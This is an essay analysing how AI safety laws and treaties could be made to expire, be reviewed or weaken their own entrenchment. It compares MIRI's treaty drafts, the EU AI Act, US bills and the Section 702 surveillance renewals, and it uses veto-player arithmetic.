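# Sunset clauses, review triggers and self-limiting entrenchment for AI safety regimes

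## The charge of indefinite control and the limits offered in reply

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, treaties and bodies that restrict or supervise the development of dangerous AI. Some supporters want the regime to be hard to repeal, because they expect competition between firms and between states to weaken any rule that an ordinary vote can undo. Critics reply that nobody can say when AI will stop being dangerous, so a regime built to resist repeal amounts to indefinite control. Several legal devices, most of them much older than concern about AI, offer a compromise: expiry dates, compulsory renewal votes, reviews triggered by a date or event, stated conditions for dissolution, and barriers to repeal that weaken over time.

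*Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, 2023) describes a debate on pausing AI in which every participant thought AI was dangerous, perhaps dangerous enough to destroy the world. They could not agree on what a pause was, or whether it would make things better or worse.

### Why safety rules erode

Suppose a country sets up a Frontier Licensing Board. A firm needs a licence from the Board to train an AI system using more than a certain amount of computing power, and the Board grants one only after six months of safety tests.

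A firm that waits six months loses ground to a firm that doesn't. In some trades customers make up the difference, as when parents pay extra for a safer pram. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hit strangers, so the careful firm recovers only part of what its care costs. The careless firm's rivals then have to match it or fall behind. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the general pattern to 80,000 Hours: once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

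The same thing can happen between countries. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), calls it a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the United States slows down, China can speed up, and either could break a promise to try to get ahead before the other finds out. Regulation in one country also puts whoever obeys it at a disadvantage. So legislators in the Board's country will hear every year that the Board is handing the industry to foreigners.

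This problem grows over time, because opponents of a law that a bare majority can repeal need to win in only one session. If the chance of repeal is 10 percent a year, the Board has about one chance in eight of lasting twenty years. This is the argument for entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary rule.

Recent history gives the argument some support. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) compares the legal forms of AI protections and finds that executive measures are fast but often revocable, while statutes are slow but durable. But the European Union postponed some of the statutory duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 before becoming law. Neither case shows that competition caused the delay or the lapse.

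The pressure may also be weaker than the simple story implies. MacAskill points out that rival states would probably detect each other's cheating, which turns a one-off dilemma into a repeated one, where cooperation is much easier. He adds that leaders already in power have little wish to risk an upheaval. Domestic entrenchment also does not restrain foreign competitors. A two-thirds rule can keep the Board in existence while foreign developers overtake the firms it licenses, so the erosion argument supports a treaty that is hard to leave more than a statute that is hard to repeal.

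### The charge

The erosion argument has no end date, because it applies for as long as somebody could gain by building dangerous AI, which may be forever. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for instance, proposes a halt with no fixed end date, lasting until development can proceed without the risks the paper describes.

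Suppose, using invented figures, that the Board costs society $100 billion a year in forgone benefits and that its supporters value the catastrophe it might prevent at $1,000 trillion. Keeping the Board for another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than one in ten thousand. No foreseeable evidence could show that the reduction is smaller than that, so the supporters can win the argument each year on the same grounds. A critic may fairly ask what observation would ever count against renewal.

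A record without disasters doesn't show whether the Board is needed, because no disaster would occur if the Board worked or if there was never any danger. Finke (2026) similarly argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an absence of incidents under restrictions is poor evidence that development without them would be safe.

The people who write the Board's statute also know less about AI than their successors will. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, rely on this when they discuss who should govern the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They expect that later people, with more thought and AI's help, will design the project's government far better. If that is right, a two-thirds rule lets a poorly informed majority today overrule a well-informed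 majority of 60 percent in twenty years.

The Board's officials acquire reasons to keep it going, because its staff have careers there and its inspectors have expertise that is worth little elsewhere. Licensed firms may also come to like a barrier that keeps newcomers out. Finke expects that somebody may spend resources to keep an agreement in force even after safe and beneficial development becomes possible. Much of the evidence on whether such development has become possible would come from the Board itself.

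Entrenchment also makes mistakes last longer. The Board's computing threshold might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that need less computing power. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends institutions that keep adapting to feedback, because changes in AI systems and their use are hard to predict. A legislature can partly answer this objection by entrenching the Board's existence and leaving the threshold to ordinary amendment. But someone then has to decide which provisions to entrench, and a hostile majority that cannot abolish the Board could raise the threshold until no firm needs a licence.

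The most serious version of the charge is that AGI could enforce a regime's rules so effectively that later generations might never be able to repeal them. In the past, rules weakened partly because the people who made them died and their successors wanted other things. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how AGI could change this. A dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, put it in command of police and military machines, and store copies of it in several places. The power could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.

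This danger is greatest where a state or coalition denies AGI to others and keeps it for itself. It doesn't arise under every safety regime. If the Board had succeeded in preventing AGI, for example, it would have no AGI with which to enforce its statute.

### The devices and their defaults

Each of the devices can be written into the Board's statute. Plain entrenchment, for example, might require a two-thirds vote of parliament to abolish the Board, while other laws need only a bare majority.

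A *sunset clause* ends a law or body on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. For example, the Board might close at the end of its seventh year unless parliament votes to keep it. That vote is called *reauthorization*, or renewal.

A *review trigger* is a date, event or measured threshold that requires someone to re-examine a regime but does not end it. For example, the minister might have to report on the Board every two years, and also within ninety days of any serious accident involving a licensed system. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aircraft certification, recommends combining event and calendar triggers, so that a review happens after a set interval if no event has prompted one sooner. By its standard, no current AI governance instrument properly states when it becomes out of date, and the result is "implicit permanent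 validity".

A *termination condition* is a stated fact about the world that should end the regime once it becomes true. For example, the statute might dissolve the Board when an expert panel certifies that developers can reliably control systems of a given capability. Finke distinguishes this from a relaxation condition, which loosens the restriction but keeps the regime in place, such as by raising the computing limit one step.

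*Self-limiting entrenchment* is entrenchment whose terms make it weaker, narrower or easier to undo over time. For example, Parliament might need a two-thirds majority to abolish the Board in the first ten years, three fifths in the next ten, and a bare majority after that.

These devices differ most in the *default*, meaning what happens to the regime if nobody decides anything. The Board continues under plain entrenchment and closes under a sunset clause. A review trigger does not change the default, so the Board continues even if parliament receives a damning report and ignores it. A termination condition also leaves the Board in place until someone certifies that the condition has been met.

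### Two ways to fail

A limit can fail by letting the regime outlive its purpose. For example, the Board might still delay medical research for six months at a time after the tests have become routine or the dangerous designs have turned out not to work. A limit can also fail by ending the regime while the danger remains. If Parliament is busy or deadlocked in year seven, the Board could lapse and firms could start the training runs they have been preparing. Finke expects developers to prepare this way under any fixed time limit they believe nobody will renew, and adds that the expiry date gives everyone who wants to influence the decision a time to organize around.

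Every device trades one failure against the other, and some of them invite both.

| Device | Error it guards against | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment with no end date | Repeal under competitive pressure while the danger remains | The regime outlives its purpose, and its mistakes stay in force |
| Sunset clause with reauthorization | The regime continues because nobody bothers to end it | The regime lapses through deadlock or lobbying while the danger remains |
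| Review trigger | Nobody notices that the facts have changed | A review with no consequence, after which an outdated regime continues |
| Termination condition | An end date that has nothing to do with the danger | A condition nobody can meet, or one that developers can meet on paper only |
| Self-limiting entrenchment | Early voters bind later ones for ever | The barrier falls on schedule although the danger has not |

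A legislature's choice should depend on which error it can undo. Defenders of strong entrenchment say that keeping the Board a year longer than needed forgoes a year of benefits, while a catastrophe in the year after it lapses may be irreversible. I would not rely much on that asymmetry without knowing how the regime enforces its rules.

The argument that overregulation can be undone but an AI catastrophe cannot applies to a licensing board that a later parliament can abolish, but not to a world authority that nobody could remove, because a mistake in creating that authority would also be permanent.

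Finke's ratings of the options suggest that the end conditions that are easiest to verify tend to track the danger least accurately. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability, because anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy, because the date is unrelated to the risk. He rates progress in safety research and in society's preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. An agreement with no end condition gets a medium for accuracy, better than the fixed date. These are one author's qualitative judgments, but the pattern is plausible.

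### Four answers

One group wants to postpone lasting decisions until the acute risk is over. MacAskill, quoted at length in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), proposes a "long reflection", a stable period, perhaps of many centuries, in which humanity is safe from calamity and can work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. This would avoid settling permanent rules in a hurry, but some institution would have to keep the world safe in the meantime. MacAskill accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. However, a provisional arrangement that lasts for centuries is hard to tell from a permanent one, and its supporters need to explain who would declare the acute risk over.

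Others accept a permanent regime, at least for some kinds of AI. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre for the view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, which implies that an agreement should have no termination condition. If nobody can make a technology safe, a prohibition that expires only delays the accident. Aguirre's later writing is less absolute. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes blocking uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI, and describes holding off "at least for a while". The practical objection to a permanent regime is that a state with no lawful way out may leave unlawfully. Finke thinks a violation is more likely when an agreement preserves too little of its members' sovereignty, so a permanent regime might turn out less durable than one with an exit.

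Robin Hanson comes closest to rejecting entrenchment altogether. He argues that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to bring about a long reflection, would risk freezing values because it could come to dominate everyone else. Competition may also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that central regulators would make them converge much faster. Matthew Barnett's objection is narrower. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he considers an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one and probably harmful on balance. He notes that societies lifted some moratoriums quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from different organisms), but later wrote others into law as indefinite bans.

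Much of the disagreement with Hanson is about facts. He doubts that one AI system could rapidly outgrow everyone else, so he thinks the regime would add little safety and have serious drawbacks. A reader who finds that scenario more likely will weigh the benefits and drawbacks differently. Open competition also doesn't guarantee that the future stays open. In *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) worries that even after people have solved the technical problem of controlling AI, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

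The remaining view, which MacAskill also holds, is that built-in limits can reconcile protection with freedom to change course. In *How to Make the Future Better* he proposes that every major new law or institution should carry a reauthorization clause. The term might be twenty years, or it might be measured in the amount of computation the world has performed, so that the vote would come sooner if AI sped everything up. Thomas Jefferson wanted something similar for constitutions. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill and Hadshar would govern a multilateral AGI project in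 the same way.

Intelsat is good evidence that a time limit can make an agreement easier to reach, but weaker evidence that a time limit is safe. If the second round of talks had failed, the members would have lost a satellite network, not a barrier against catastrophe. That problem applies directly to Finke's proposal for a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end, whether or not AI has become safer.

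## What AI laws and treaty drafts say about their own end

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a treaty text that, unlike Finke's five-year agreement, has no end date. Its Article XV opens, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

The unlimited-duration clause proposed for an AI treaty comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but such a clause doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had no end date, and the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

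### A treaty with no end date

The draft prohibits training runs above a computing threshold, for example 10^24 operations, and restricts research that would make AI more capable. Inspectors would monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, governs the agreement and can amend it by consensus. Other parties can only make recommendations. While the Council has two members, those two governments could rewrite any article, including the one on duration, without another country's consent. Either could also block an amendment that every other country wanted. Scher and colleagues consider the consensus rule a strength because it protects the terms from short-term pressure to relax them. Thresholds and definitions are easier to change because the agreement's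 technical body can revise them unless the Council vetoes it.

The Council would invite all parties to a review conference every three years. In wording borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the conference is meant to make sure the agreement is achieving its purposes. Article XIV doesn't require the conference to consider whether the danger has passed, though a delegate could raise the question, and it gives the conference no power to loosen anything. The drafters acknowledge that AI may move too fast for a three-year interval. The NPT is an imperfect precedent for unlimited duration, because it came into force in 1970 and its members extended it indefinitely only in 1995.

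A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a phrase common in arms-control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the Council's control or permanently disable them. The prohibition still applies to a state after it withdraws. If credible evidence emerges that the state is working toward superintelligence, other states may take "Protective Actions" against it, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

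Scher and colleagues made these terms harsher than those they found in older treaties because one departure could set off a race. They concede that barriers to withdrawal can fail, since North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. The terms would also affect the parties unequally, because a small country would probably have to surrender its chips, but nobody could easily take them from the United States or China.

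### The missing off-ramp

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's founder and president, do not want the regime to last forever. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a worldwide halt, and a page on its website titled *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers no. They doubt that anyone can stop AI research completely, and expect somebody would eventually find a much cheaper way to build dangerous systems or get around the ban. They guess that holding humanity at its present level of competence forever would require draconian control of what people think and do, and they would consider it a poor choice even without such control.

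Some arithmetic supports the worry about control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. To keep up, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they track to a third each year. Starting from 16 chips, they would be tracking single chips by the middle of the third year. The draft restricts research to slow this algorithmic progress, but if some of that research continues anyway, a regime of unlimited duration has to become steadily more intrusive or less effective.

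Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred "off-ramp" is to use the time the restrictions provide to develop biotechnology that makes some future people much more intelligent, in the hope that those people could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. Scher and colleagues suggest that conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years. They also mention an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. They add that world leaders might also set requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

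These are quite different tests. A successful research field might satisfy the list within ten or twenty years, without any change in human biology. Enhanced researchers would take longer, since someone would first have to develop the enhancement technology and the enhanced children might then have to grow up. Neither test appears in the articles on revision and duration, where a government would look for a legal way out.

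The same draft contains termination conditions for the use of force, which could have served as a model for the missing provision. Under Article XII, a state that attacks a data center must publish the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or once the attacking state concludes that the threat has abated.

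Leaving the conditions out can reasonably be defended, because nobody yet knows what proof of safety would look like and a list written now might name the wrong tests. The Council can also end the agreement whenever its members agree that the danger is over, but this requires both the United States and China to want it to end. Suppose alignment research succeeds in 2045, and one of the two governments expects to lose its military lead once development restarts. That government could withhold its consent, and the draft would give the others no agreed standard for calling the refusal unreasonable.

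A small change would remove much of this problem. The review conference could be required to vote on whether the listed conditions hold, and the Council to respond publicly. This would weaken the protection very little, since the Council would still have to agree before anything changed. Someone would still need to certify the conditions, which is difficult for reasons a later section discusses.

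The book's website also has its own version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same duration and withdrawal terms but different voting rules. An amendment needs the support of a third of the parties to be formally considered, and then every party must accept it. If the fifteen-member Executive Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under either procedure, one government can stop the rest from ending the treaty. If membership reached the NPT's 191, that veto would entrench the treaty far more strongly than a two-thirds rule in a national parliament would.

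Yet under the same draft, a majority of the Council could change the computing thresholds. Fundamental revisions to the purpose of an article need a full amendment, so the Council could not lawfully raise a threshold so far that the ban meant nothing, but it could still relax the ban a good deal. The draft also contains a short sunset clause. If delay would be a security risk, the agency's Director-General may change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

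### Campaigns

Campaigners usually state the end condition more plainly than treaty drafters do, but leave out the procedures for applying it. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose supporters include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill discussed below, quotes both conditions in its findings.

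The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so they are necessary for lifting it but perhaps not sufficient. A government could agree that scientists had reached a consensus and that the public consented, and still keep the prohibition without contradicting the statement. The test also differs from MIRI's because it requires public consent, and voters might reject a system that every expert thought safe.

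Other campaigners specify periods of time, but as minimums or targets rather than expiry dates. The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the bill also quotes, asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a first set of measures that should prevent superintelligence for twenty years if governments carry them out properly.

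### Laws in force

The European Union's AI Act has no expiry date. Instead, Article 112 of the text adopted in 2024 requires regular reviews. The European Commission must consider each year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the Commission found the Act obsolete, it could propose an amendment, but the Act would stay in force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed it.

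Article 97 is closer to a sunset clause. It gives the Commission the power to adjust certain parts of the Act on its own, including the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and is then renewed for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. It therefore continues by default, whereas under an ordinary sunset clause it would lapse. If either body objected, companies' duties would stay in place, but the Commission would lose its quickest way to update them. The same threshold would then apply to increasingly capable systems until the legislators changed it themselves.

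California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Those duties have no expiry date. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 included an expiry date. The act created a state AI office and requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. It was originally due to be repealed in May 2025, about a year after it took effect, but before then the legislature moved the date to July 2027. The act survived its first sunset, but this is weak evidence of how a costly safety regime would fare, because companies have much less reason to fight a requirement to disclose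 a chatbot than a requirement to stop training one.

### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also preempt (override) state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

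According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the preemption of state law expires three years after enactment. The summary mentions no expiry for the federal safety rules, which include developers' duties, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

The draft also sets a second time limit, on funding. It authorizes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license the auditors. After that, the Center would keep its legal powers and could charge fees to auditors and large developers. Congress could also keep funding it without a new authorization. But a Congress that disliked the audits could cut their funding without repealing anything, and it would face that decision at about the time preemption expired.

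The three-year limit did not satisfy critics of preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the present floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling, and called preemption a "generational mistake". Trahan's office replied that Congress could set standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers better than the states could, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. Her office listed three frontier safety laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, among those the draft would "federalize". So even a state law with no expiry date could lose its force for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the preemption.

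The sponsors have since split up the package. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. He thought the House might vote on a recombined package in December. Saxena describes the preemption as lasting three years "unless Congress renews it".

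A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development, according to a 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They unveiled the bill on 23 September, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

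Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore cover AGI as well. The summary names no finding that would make such a system lawful. Even some supporters seem to have something short of a permanent ban in mind. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

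The temporary pause lasts until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. The summary gives no end date, so the agency controls how long the pause lasts. If the Senate refused to confirm the agency's head, the pause might go on for years. A president who opposed the pause could end it in months by having the agency issue lenient rules.

Sanders had tried another kind of condition in March 2026 with the data center bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the gains from AI, and prevented new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

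The list is largely symbolic in law because the moratorium would continue until Congress expressly declared it over. A company could not argue in court that Congress had met every condition, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the listed laws. The list does publicly commit its supporters to what they demand in return for their votes. But much of the list concerns wages, electricity and the environment, so the moratorium could outlast the danger from AI or end while the danger remained.

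The bill's export controls, in Section 4, would ban sales of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would end for each country when it passed such laws. The section has no provision for ending the ban when the domestic moratorium ends.

### Where the expiry dates fall

| Instrument | Duration | Review | Who can end it, and by what vote |
|---|---|---|---|
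| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | Unlimited | Conference every three years | Executive Council by consensus; a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice |
| Treaty draft on the book's website | Unlimited | Conference every three years | All parties, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends it; same withdrawal terms |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | At least until scientific consensus and public buy-in | None stated | Nobody named |
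| EU AI Act: duties | No expiry date | Yearly on some lists; whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council, by new legislation |
| EU AI Act: delegated powers | Five years, renewed by silence | Commission report nine months before the first term ends | Parliament or Council, by objecting to renewal or revoking the power |
| California SB 53 | No expiry date | Yearly advice on definitions from 2027 | State legislature, by ordinary law |
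| Utah AI Policy Act | Until July 2027, after one extension | The renewal decision itself | Lapses unless the legislature acts |
| Great American AI Act draft: safety duties | No expiry in the sponsor's summary | None stated for the duties as a whole | Congress, by ordinary law |
| Great American AI Act draft: preemption | Three years | The renewal decision itself | Lapses unless Congress acts |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Permanent | None stated in the summary | Congress, by ordinary law |
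| Sanders–Casar pause | Until a new agency has rules and review procedures | None stated in the summary | The new agency, by completing them |
| Data center moratorium bill | Until listed laws pass and one ends it | Quarterly reports | Congress, by ordinary law |

Outside Utah, the fixed terms in this table apply to powers granted to governments. Congress may override the states for three years, and the Commission may adjust the AI Act for five years. The thirty-day limit in the book's treaty also applies to such a power, the Director-General's emergency powers. Most duties on AI companies continue until someone repeals them.

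This may just reflect bargaining. Legislators who dislike a new power will sometimes accept it for a few years, and Trahan had faced strong opposition to preemption. The pattern also rests on a dozen or so prominent texts, several of which will probably never become law, so it doesn't show that legislators never put a sunset on AI safety duties. But it is evidence against the idea that current AI laws already limit themselves, because the main safety statutes and proposals covered here at most require a review of companies' duties.

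A rule described as permanent can be easier to end than one described as temporary. Congress could repeal the Sanders–Casar ban like any other law, with majorities in both houses and the president's signature, although in practice most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. MIRI's leaders say that their regime should be temporary, yet one government's refusal could keep their colleagues' draft treaty in force, and a country that left would remain subject to the prohibition. The charge of indefinite control therefore applies more strongly to the treaty drafts than to the American bills. Congress can already repeal an ordinary statute, but with an expiry date, the law's supporters would need to assemble a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to end it.

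## How an expiry date changes who must act

Creating, renewing or repealing a US federal law ordinarily requires the agreement of three *veto players*: the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. (Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does.) If a law has an expiry date, its supporters need all three to agree to renew it, whereas without one its opponents would need all three to agree to repeal it.

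Suppose the Frontier Licensing Board belonged to a country with the same three veto players. If the Board's statute is permanent, opponents have to get a repeal through both chambers and persuade the president to sign it, so the Board survives if any one of the three refuses. If the statute expires after seven years, supporters have to get a renewal past all three, and a single refusal ends the Board. Delay can also decide the outcome. If a committee chair never schedules a vote, a permanent Board continues, but a temporary one closes when its statute expires.

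### The arithmetic of three vetoes

Suppose each of the three veto players is 80 percent likely to favour the Board, independently of the others. Opponents can repeal a permanent statute only if all three turn against it, so the Board survives a repeal attempt with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If the statute expires, renewal needs all three in favour, and the probability of that is only 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, even though the players and their opinions are the same.

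The gap grows with the number of veto players:

| Veto players, each 80% likely to favour the law | Permanent law survives a challenge | Temporary law wins renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |

A parliament with one powerful chamber, whose majority also forms the government, is close to the top row. A sunset clause there mostly changes who has to find time for a vote. Treaties can be far below the bottom row. If twenty governments must all agree to continue a treaty and each is 95 percent likely to agree, the chance of renewal is only 36 percent.

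Each renewal adds to the risk that the law will lapse. If each of three veto players is 99 percent likely to agree, one renewal succeeds 97 percent of the time, but ten in a row succeed only about 74 percent of the time. If each is 80 percent likely to agree, all ten renewals succeed about one time in 800, while a permanent law would survive ten repeal attempts 92 percent of the time.

Real veto players belong to parties and react to the same events, so their decisions aren't independent. If the three always agreed, a permanent law and a renewal would both survive 80 percent of the time. Correlation therefore makes the permanent law less safe and the temporary law safer than the simple calculation suggests. It can also make a renewal fail suddenly. According to House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 147 House Democrats voted in 2024 to renew Section 702, a surveillance law discussed below.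 Only seven voted for a short extension in June 2026, after the president made an appointment that almost the whole party opposed.

Support also depends on what would happen if the vote failed. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh 2015) models renewal as a choice between a new bill and the permanent law that would apply without it, not between the new bill and the expiring policy. Suppose the deciding senator would like AI developers to spend two months on safety tests. The Board requires six, and without the Board the requirement would be zero. If she judges each rule by its distance from two months, she prefers no tests to six months of them, so she would vote against renewing the Board's rule unchanged but would accept a weaker one of up to four months. If a separate permanent law already required one month of tests, she would accept no more than three.

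If she comes to believe that untested systems could kill a great many people, zero months looks much worse to her than six, and she votes for the plain renewal. Fear of a lapse can raise support in this way, which is why supporters of a temporary law talk so much about the danger of losing it as the expiry date approaches. But if her colleagues dread the lapse more than she does, she can demand something for her vote, perhaps something unrelated to AI. A politician who favours the Board may then vote against renewing it, so 80 percent support for the regime doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of a yes vote.

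### The case for temporary laws

Congress has long passed statutes that end on a fixed date unless it renews them. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) explains the difference between such statutes and permanent ones partly in terms of information. Legislators know least about a danger when it is new, and a temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. By year seven, the Board would have seven years of test results. Parliament could amend a permanent law on the same evidence, but it would have no obligation to review it.

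Temporary laws also make bargaining easier, as Intelsat's interim agreements did, because a mistake does less harm and doubters get another vote. But each renewal adds work. If a permanent statute takes 100 days of legislative work to pass, and a temporary one takes 60 days plus 30 for each renewal, the temporary one takes less work until the second renewal, which brings its total to 120 days. Gersen's framework distinguishes the work of enacting a law from the work of keeping it in force.

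His case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks for three years. Congress has since extended the program several times, most recently to the end of 2027. This history is good evidence for the bargaining argument but weaker evidence that reconsidering a program leads legislators to end it.

For critics of indefinite control, the effect on the executive may matter most. A president who wants to keep the Board's powers can veto a repeal, and Congress then needs two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the powers have an expiry date, a bare majority in one chamber can end them by refusing to renew them, and the president can't veto that.

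Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes that sunsets tend to give lawmakers more information or flexibility. Much of her evidence comes from tax law, where Congress can make a tax break look cheap in budget forecasts by giving it an early expiry date. The firms that benefit then have to lobby and donate again before each renewal. The Board would attract the same lobbying and donations, with licensed firms paying to keep their barrier against newcomers and unlicensed firms paying to remove it.

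Kysar's objection is strongest where a renewal involves money and nobody learns much between votes. AI changes fast enough that a vote after seven years would probably rest on different facts. But legislators have to learn those facts, which are often held by the agency whose powers are expiring.

### Section 702, a temporary law since 2008

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let American intelligence agencies collect the messages and calls of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target talks to an American, the American's words are stored in the same database as the target's, and the FBI can search it for that American without a warrant.

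Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to put key parts of a surveillance program begun under President George W. Bush into law, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Congress set an expiry date and renewed the section in 2012 and January 2018. In December 2023 it added a four-month extension to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The new deadline was 19 April 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) explained it to members two days beforehand. The Senate missed that deadline by minutes, and President Biden signed a two-year renewal.

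Critics won a concession in the 2024 renewal, which wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches about Americans into law. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The law can't have caused all of the fall, since the FBI already had the approval rules when Congress enacted them. The approaching vote may have encouraged the FBI to fix the problem first, but we can't tell from the figures alone.

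The two-year renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it unchanged for 18 months, while a group of Republicans and Democrats wanted to require warrants for searches about Americans. After a five-year version failed in the House, Congress passed a ten-day extension on 17 April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. A further extension moved the deadline from 30 April to 12 June.

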